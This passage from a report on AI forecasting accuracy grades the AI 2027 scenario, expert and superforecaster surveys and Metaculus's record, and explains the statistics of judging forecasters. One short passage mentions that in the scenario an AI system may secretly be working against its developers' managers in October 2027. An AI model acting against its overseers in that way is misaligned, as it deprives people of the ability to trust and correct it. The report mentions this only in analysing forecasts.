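The delay could carry forward in more than one way. In August 2026, reality was four months behind the scenario. If it stayed four months behind, the superhuman coder would arrive in July 2027 and superintelligence in April 2028. If events instead kept moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, those dates would be November 2027 and November 2028. The August evidence fits both assumptions equally well, but their dates for superintelligence are seven months apart.

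The delay could also grow. The February projection allowed for this because the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At a constant 65% pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their model moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The formula they used in August does not correct for this slowdown, or for the opposite possibility that AI research assistance makes up lost time.

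Even a perfectly measured multiplier would leave most of the uncertainty. The scenario allows one year, 2027, for AI to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Dividing 12 months by a multiplier of 90% or 70% gives 13 or 17 months. On its own, that narrow range would mislead readers about how precisely anyone can date superintelligence.

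### Which links have been tested

| Link in the chain | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better agents change programming | Tested. It happened, with benchmark scores later than predicted |
| Coding agents speed up AI research | Partly tested. The estimates were well behind in August and ahead in November |
| Chinese leaders respond by centralising AI research | Tested. It had not happened by August 2026 |
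| Faster research leads to a superhuman coder | Not due until March 2027 |
| A superhuman coder leads to a superhuman AI researcher in five months | Untested |
| A superhuman AI researcher leads to superintelligence in four months | Untested |

The technical milestones do not depend on the missed stage about China, since OpenBrain could build a superhuman coder without it. The miss matters more for how the story ends. In October 2027 OpenBrain's managers must decide whether to stop using a system that may be working against them, and the main argument for continuing is that a centralised Chinese project is two months behind. With weaker competition from China, they could choose differently, although the close race among American companies might create similar pressure.

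The step from coder to researcher depends on what AI 2027 calls research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In the scenario, taste lags behind coding. OpenBrain's AI matches only the 25th percentile of the company's scientists in January 2027, and the company keeps its human researchers after coding is fully automated because taste is hard to train. Early results suggest that the real order may be different. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary findings from P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose results can be checked. If that also holds for open-ended research, the gap between the coder and researcher milestones could be shorter than five months, and a grader would have to mark the scenario as right about the stages but wrong about what separates them.

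The scenario's next predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. In February the authors listed the levels it implies for that date: annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, and AI software research running 1.9 times as fast as without AI. Only the last directly measures the feedback that drives the 2027 stages. The authors expected that, even once all four results were known, it would be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

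## How accurate have experts, skilled forecasters and the public been about AI?

*AI 2027* reflects the views of a few people who expected fast progress. Surveys have asked hundreds of researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI with specific dates, and some of those dates have passed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

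| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

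The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected slower progress. All four results showed faster progress than expected, which means more than a single surprise would, since events with a 25% chance do happen. If the results were unrelated, one person with the experts' views would give all four together a 0.2% chance. But they are closely related, because all four depend on how fast language models improve. Allowing for that, the same person could put the joint probability as high as 8.6%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. For the superforecasters, the same two calculations give 0.003% and 2.3%. The four results are therefore closer to one large surprise about language models than to four separate ones.

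Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters must have done relatively better on subjects other than AI, so the overall tie is weak evidence of who is better at forecasting AI.

Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In all six of these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters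 did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so the AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect enthusiasm for their field as well as knowledge of it.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that most participants share, as they did on the AI tests.

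Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat "no change". These results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on both.

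### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. A few had strong forecasting records, and Cotra, whose 2026 predictions came up earlier, finished third.

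The last column of this table shows the actual change as a percentage of the change the median respondent predicted, so 100% is a perfect forecast and higher figures mean the forecast was too low.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change / predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
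| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were very accurate. Human experts set the level that scores 1 on RE-Bench, and respondents correctly expected AI to pass it. But the RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thought other models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the maximum possible score according to the survey's own information.

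Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it believed the outcome was 66.3%. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, so the forecast was almost 13 points too low. The Cybench forecast was also too low.

Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often did not extend the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies not to publicize high scores, since skill at hacking might bring unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were competing hard for high scores and that progress on a benchmark is usually quick once it starts. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not risen further. One possible cause is that the last problems were harder for every model. In Epoch AI's own tests, all the models together had solved 87% of the problems at least once, which was still just below the median forecast.

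Respondents were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey used an old starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue was running at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from that newer figure. Even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. Someone who extended the trend would therefore have done better on Cybench but would still have been wrong about revenue.

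The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating for each of four dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result.

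The weapons forecast failed because respondents paid too little attention to the possibility that AI would give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which OpenAI's rule covered. The rule also covered helping experts invent new kinds of threat. Respondents doubted that AI would do that, and Epoch AI thought they were right.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's dates. It also can't show that people who follow AI closely forecast better than the XPT's participants did, because its respondents were forecasting only one year ahead.

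### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. Superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. The surveys have come out monthly since June 2025, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

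For quantities, panellists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles, so graders can check the width of each person's range as well as its midpoint. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A median from LEAP shows neither. Panellists also explain their answers in writing, which makes it easier to find out why a forecast failed.

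Most of LEAP's questions have distant deadlines, but events overtook the forecasts on two benchmark questions almost at once. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question can now only resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for that year was too low.

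A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems solved. That is still a clear underestimate, but the score is a noisy measure because each problem changes it by nearly seven percentage points.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was already too low, and in 18 days the measure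 had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected over eight months. The rise was so fast partly because of METR's schedule, since the measure changes only when METR tests a new model.

### The Millennium Prize question

One LEAP question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Murphy and colleagues highlighted the median expert's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the panel's probabilities for two earlier deadlines, from a survey that closed in mid-September 2025.

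| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The first solution came less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs the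 next day.

That may not count as a 10% event coming true, because LEAP's question has a demanding resolution rule. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have made it without AI.

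In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how he used the Clay Mathematics Institute's rule for when a problem counts as solved. At least two years must have passed since the solution was published, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mayland concluded success by the end of 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became, and gave it a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

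The Clay Mathematics Institute has kept to its prize rules, saying in December that a computer check was not enough because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026). It is up to the Forecasting Research Institute whether Clay's recognition of the result could already count as a "credible report" for LEAP. The ranking of the two forecasts for 2027 depends on that decision.

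| Reading of the rule | Result at the end of 2027 | Brier score for 10% | Brier score for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that a solution exists is enough | Yes, if the institute makes one | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The two-year condition must be met first | No | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

It is too early to enter either score, because the deadline is more than a year away. Like the Sudan question, the 2030 and 2040 forecasts should not be scored until their deadlines.

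The rule also makes the 10% a poor measure of what experts believed about AI. Many who gave low probabilities cited the two-year wait, so some of them may have expected a proof by 2027 and still answered 2%. The 2040 forecast is a better measure, because a two-year wait matters much less over 15 years. The median expert still saw a 40% chance that the answer in 2040 would be no. Some panellists argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current kinds of AI could not produce, and that success in contest mathematics was a poor guide to progress on them. The typical panellist probably expected AI mathematics to develop more slowly than it has, though we can't tell from this question how much more slowly.

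Panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis was much closer on timing, although a competitor produced the proof, about two months after his period ended. This doesn't justify trusting company heads in general, as Amodei's prediction about code shows.

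### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The oldest of these forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It received answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts combined the answers into a single probability curve for each milestone. The dates below are when the 2016 curves reached 50%.

| Milestone | 2016 date | What happened |
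|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Reached at about that time |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached about three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached more than 20 years early |
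| Routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | Partly reached |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

The verdicts on essays, translation and the Putnam competition are judgment calls, since AI Impacts did not write these milestones as strictly as LEAP writes its questions. The Putnam verdict is still safe, because systems that can win Olympiad gold and help prove the Riemann hypothesis have passed the level of the best undergraduates. The theorem milestone is harder to settle because it requires AI to choose what to prove, and the great successes of 2026 were answers to questions people had asked long before.

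Looking only at the milestones that AI has reached would make the researchers seem uniformly too cautious, for the reason given earlier about early arrivals. Laundry folding is a counterexample. The researchers expected a robot to do it at a shop worker's speed a generation before a program could match the best mathematics students, but the mathematics milestone came first. Their dates for everyday language tasks were much more accurate.

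Respondents to the 2023 survey gave each of three further milestones at least a 50% chance by 2028: building from scratch a website that takes payments, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular artist's new work. The agents that OpenAI's researchers now use suggest that AI reached the first two well before 2028. Checking the third would require a listening test, which would have to compare the AI's song with new work by the same artist to be convincing.

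Forecasts for AI in general moved more abruptly. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT came out, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. A change that large in one year suggests that the 2022 date rested on weak evidence or that researchers overreacted to the news.

These long-range answers are also inconsistent, which a grader can see before the forecast dates arrive. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Different people answered each version, as with the Istanbul forecasts about Poland, but anyone who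 quotes 2047 as the researchers' view should know that the other wording produced a date 69 years later.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In 2022 the superforecasters were clearly more sceptical about AI than the experts. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters were about as sceptical as its experts on some questions and less sceptical on others.

| LEAP forecast, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
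|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median year when the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's expected importance by 2040, on a 10-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change in that figure since mid-2025 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

On Nate Silver's importance scale, electricity is an 8 and credit cards are a 7. The superforecasters' revision was twice as large as the experts'. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median year for its arrival was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Superforecasters' past scepticism is therefore a poor guide to their current views.

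Their revisions went in the direction that events supported but don't show that the new forecasts are accurate. The small differences between the groups are also weak evidence of who is right. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Groups that read the same news and background notes can easily agree and be wrong together, as they probably were about the Millennium Prize.

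The public has the weakest record. In the XPT it did much worse than the specialists, and in LEAP it usually expects less from AI than experts do. In the 2025 surveys, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. By the end of 2025, AI had already scored 40.7%.

### Which errors recur

Broad panels have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too low on the XPT's three language tests and the Olympiad, and again three years later on LEAP's programming test. The time-horizon forecasts will probably also prove too low. AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, did better, with two close forecasts and two that were too low.

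SWE-bench Verified is the main exception, since AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on it. Both forecasts started from a score that was already high. Readers of LEAP's benchmark forecasts therefore have good reason to expect a result above the median forecast while the current score is low, but less reason once AI has solved most of the problems. The right correction is also likely to shrink as panellists learn from their mistakes, so the XPT's error is probably too large a correction for a forecast made in 2026.

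Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been both too high and too low. AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated revenue and were too doubtful that AI would help with weapons. Amodei greatly overestimated the share of code that AI would write across the economy, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about AI doing laundry. These cases have little in common except a lack of good data to extrapolate from. Epoch AI drew a similar lesson from its survey and recommended collecting more data on real-world use. Until that data exists, a good record of forecasting benchmark results is a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts about jobs or profits.

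The errors in forecasts of public reaction to AI have all been overestimates. AI Digest's median respondent expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem to reach 2%, and it reached 0.625%. *AI 2027* also overestimated public reaction, using a different indicator. The two errors are not independent, because the AI Futures Project took part in both exercises and AI Digest's readers share many of its concerns. People who think about AI all day may expect others to start doing so too. The survey measure also leaves out people who are worried about AI but consider the cost of living a bigger problem.

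## How much can a few dozen resolved questions show?

Claims about who forecasts AI well usually rest on a small number of resolved questions. In 2023, a critic of Metaculus thought its AI forecasts were close to guessing, while the platform's staff, looking at much the same record, thought they were clearly better than guessing.

### Metaculus's record on AI

The Metaculus community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that this prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 over all questions and 0.237 for the category "artificial intelligence". Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the paper concluded that the community predicted AI questions "close to randomly".

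Metaculus (2023) replied in May that this category contained only some of its AI questions. With the related categories included, Metaculus had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 about dates or quantities.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

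The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result away from the middle. The baseline assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and treats every date or quantity in the permitted range as equally likely. It is a weak comparison because it uses no information about the question.

A Brier score of 0.207 can look poor or respectable. A forecaster who gave 54.5% to every outcome that occurred would get this score, which sounds close to guessing. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 71% or 29% expects about the same score.

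Metaculus ran a simulation to see how much luck could affect the score. It treated the average community forecast on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, then repeatedly drew random outcomes and calculated the Brier score. The simulated forecasts were calibrated by design, yet they scored worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score is therefore compatible with good calibration but doesn't establish it.

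The critic also looked at how far ahead users had made their forecasts, using Metaculus's figures for the narrower AI category.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus prediction, AI | Community, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

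A year ahead, the community did no better on AI than someone who always said 50%. But each row covers a different set of questions, because few stayed open for a whole year. The Metaculus prediction even seems more accurate at longer range, most likely because the 13 long-running questions suited it. Thirteen questions is also a very small sample. A calibrated forecaster who always says 70% or 30% expects a score of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over 13 independent questions, so a score of 0.254 would not be unusual.

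Other studies tested whether users expected too much progress or too little. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a July 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that users had expected too much. There, the median forecasts on 41 possible developments implied that about 17 would happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from a later tournament and found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and numbers of research papers were too high. Lowering every forecast in response to the 2021 study would therefore have made the benchmark forecasts worse.

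The most recent figure, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is a Brier score of 0.084 for the community on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions across all subjects. The 2023 score of 0.126 is much worse partly because it averages forecasts over each question's whole life. Scored at the moment of resolution, the 2023 record was 0.092. The questions have also changed since then. Metaculus has let readers filter its track record by subject since *Track record improvements* (2018), but the last published analysis of its AI questions alone appears to date from 2023. It is therefore unclear whether the community has become better at forecasting AI.

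### Sampling error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events. The expected number that happen is 14, and the standard deviation is

√(20 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2

or about 10 percentage points on the hit rate. Anything from 10 to 18 hits is ordinary, and the total falls in that range 97.5% of the time.

A poorly calibrated forecaster can also score within the same range. If events that a forecaster puts at 70% really happen only half the time, the forecaster still gets between 10 and 18 hits out of 20 in 59% of cases. Passing a 20-question test is weak evidence of calibration.

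The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it to five points takes about 80 questions, all with forecasts near 70%. A calibration curve needs that many in every band. If 64 questions are spread evenly over ten bands, each band has about six, and the standard deviation near 70% is 19 points. Metaculus drew a 50% confidence interval for each point on its AI calibration curve and found that about half of the intervals touched the diagonal. Perfect calibration would produce that result, but with so few questions, many kinds of imperfect calibration would too.

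### When one fast year moves every question

These calculations assume the questions are independent, but AI questions aren't, as the XPT's language tests showed. A better training method or a large purchase of chips can raise scores on many benchmarks in the same year.

Suppose half of all years are fast for AI and half are slow. In a fast year, each of 20 milestones has a 95% chance of arriving, and in a slow year 45%. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of year is coming should say 70% for each, and will be perfectly calibrated over many years. In any one year, though, either about 19 or about 9 milestones will probably arrive. The chance that exactly 14 (70%) arrive is less than 1%, compared with 19% if the milestones were independent.

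The correlation between any two milestones in this example is about 0.3. A standard formula converts *n* questions with an average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective number of independent questions is 20 / 6.7, or about three. The correlation raises the standard deviation of the hit rate from 10 to 27 percentage points.

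| Questions | No correlation | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

The effective number of questions can't exceed 1/r, however many a tournament adds. If the correlation is 0.3, writing 500 questions about the same year of AI progress is barely better than writing 20. Spreading questions over time helps more. Twenty questions in each of five years would be worth about 15 independent ones if the years were unrelated, but that assumption is optimistic because one long boom can cover all five.

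Even a small correlation between outcomes can make a finding easy to explain by chance. If the forecasts in the 2021 study were right and the outcomes independent, the chance that 11 or fewer of the 41 developments would happen was only 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance is roughly 20%. The study describes its questions as probably related and its evidence as weak.

Correlation between outcomes adds less noise to an average Brier score when the forecasts fall on both sides of 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 70% chance and ten harder ones 30%. A year of fast progress improves the score on the easier ten and worsens it on the harder ten, so much of the luck cancels. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.03, compared with 0.11 if all 20 forecasts were 70%. Metaculus's simulation drew every outcome independently,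 which may have distorted the spread of overall scores only slightly if its questions were well mixed. The mix doesn't make it any safer to claim that forecasters expected too much or too little progress, because a fast year makes all 20 milestones more likely to be reached.

### Comparing two forecasters

Sets of questions can differ greatly in difficulty. In the *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* on Entropic Thoughts, the blogger reports that a Brier score of 0.17 placed him 31st of 842 in one contest, while a worse score of 0.20 placed him 17th of 1,002 in another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the Metaculus community's score is 0.084 on 568 questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414.

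A valid comparison averages the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same questions, answered at the same time and with access to the same news. Using the same questions also removes much of the effect of luck. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another 70% for every event. If an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09. If it doesn't, they are 0.64 and 0.49. Their scores rise and fall together, so the difference varies much less than either score. To get the same precision from separate, equally difficult sets of questions, each forecaster would need to answer 13 times as many.

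Metaculus uses this design in FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on all kinds of subjects. The head-to-head score is Metaculus's peer score with only two competitors, the bot team and the professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bot team averaged −1.25 over 99 shared questions in early 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

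That interval includes zero, so either team may be better. If the true gap is 1.25 points, putting it two standard errors from zero would take more than 800 questions of this kind. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The two intervals are far apart, which is good evidence that the gap narrowed. About a hundred questions are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. A newer tournament does not show which team is better either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points.

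The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close to even because many of the bots' wins had larger margins. Counting only wins would have made the professionals' lead look much safer than it was.

Scoring two forecasters on the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but the outcomes can still share a cause. If one forecaster always expects faster AI progress than the other, a single fast year will decide nearly every comparison in that forecaster's favor.

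### Watching a comparison as it unfolds

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the grader fixed the number of questions beforehand. People who follow a contest tend to check the scores repeatedly and announce a winner once one forecaster is clearly ahead. If they check after every question and stop at the first apparent difference, they will find one by chance much more than 5% of the time.

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, estimate how much better one forecaster has been than another on average so far, so neither has to be better on every event. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with 95% probability. A grader can therefore check the results after every event and stop at any time. To allow this, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones early on.

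Choe and Ramdas also describe the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a sceptic says that the first forecaster has been no better than the second on average. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against this claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the sceptic is right, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, so reaching it at any point is strong evidence against the claim.

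The method works for scores with fixed limits, such as Brier scores, and makes almost no assumptions about how the events come about. Its basic form requires each event to resolve before the next forecast is made. Questions about AI often overlap for months, so a grader would need Choe and Ramdas's extension for forecasts made several steps ahead. If 20 questions all resolve on 31 December, treating them as one round would be safer.

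Choe and Ramdas tested the method on 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, comparing the statistics site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. Vegas was better on average, but it took about 10,000 games for the intervals to show this consistently. A short run can be misleading. Over the seven games of the 2019 World Series, of which the Washington Nationals won four, FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score works out at 0.302 and Vegas's at 0.295. An imaginary fan in the same paper, who gave the Nationals at least a 60% chance in every game, scores 0.274, which is better than both.

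### Luck at the top of the table

If enough people make forecasts, someone is likely to have an excellent record by chance. Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of 20 coin tosses. Each person has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 17 right, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will. Anyone who does should still expect to get only ten right in the next 20 tosses.

Real forecasters differ in skill, so a winner's record usually reflects both skill and luck. If the two contribute equally to the spread of scores, a winner can expect to keep about half of their lead over the average on new questions. The share is smaller with fewer questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random error beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

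Metaculus warns in *Can AI Outpredict Humans* that "with enough bots, one will do well purely by chance". The top ten of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but the intervals around those scores averaged about 8.5 points wide, so their order means little. One bot that answered only 51 questions had a top-five average but was ranked 41st, because the ranking uses total score, which favours forecasters who answer more questions.

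Individual rankings can also change quickly. The gap between the teams hardly changed from spring to summer, but the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine out of ten to four.

The best protection is to choose the winners on one set of questions and score them on another. FutureEval does this by picking its bot team based on questions that the professionals don't answer. For AI forecasts, the second set should also come from a different period, because more questions from the same year of fast progress would again favour forecasters who expect fast progress.

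### What a calibration failure proves

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 AI milestones a 70% chance, and only nine arrive. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see nine or fewer arrive only 1.7% of the time, so this result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. In the example with fast and slow years, the chance is about 30%, because nine is a typical result for a slow year.

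The failure shows that these 20 probabilities were too high, given what happened. It should also lower a reader's trust in the forecaster's view of how fast AI was moving that year. It doesn't show that the same person is overconfident about elections or will overestimate AI progress again next year. It also doesn't show poor discrimination, since the forecaster may still have known which milestones were closer.

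A grader can separate a wrong guess about the pace from other errors by asking for each probability twice, once assuming a fast year and once assuming a slow one. The question has to define "fast" in advance, for example by how much computing power companies add. If our forecaster had said 95% for a fast year and 45% for a slow one, nine arrivals in a slow year would be a good result.

The 2021 study included 16 questions about quantities, and for each the community gave a range that should contain the answer half the time. Only two of the ranges did, when about eight would be expected. Eight of the 14 misses were in the direction of faster or riskier progress and six were in the other direction, so a single fast or slow year can't explain them all. The ranges were probably too narrow.

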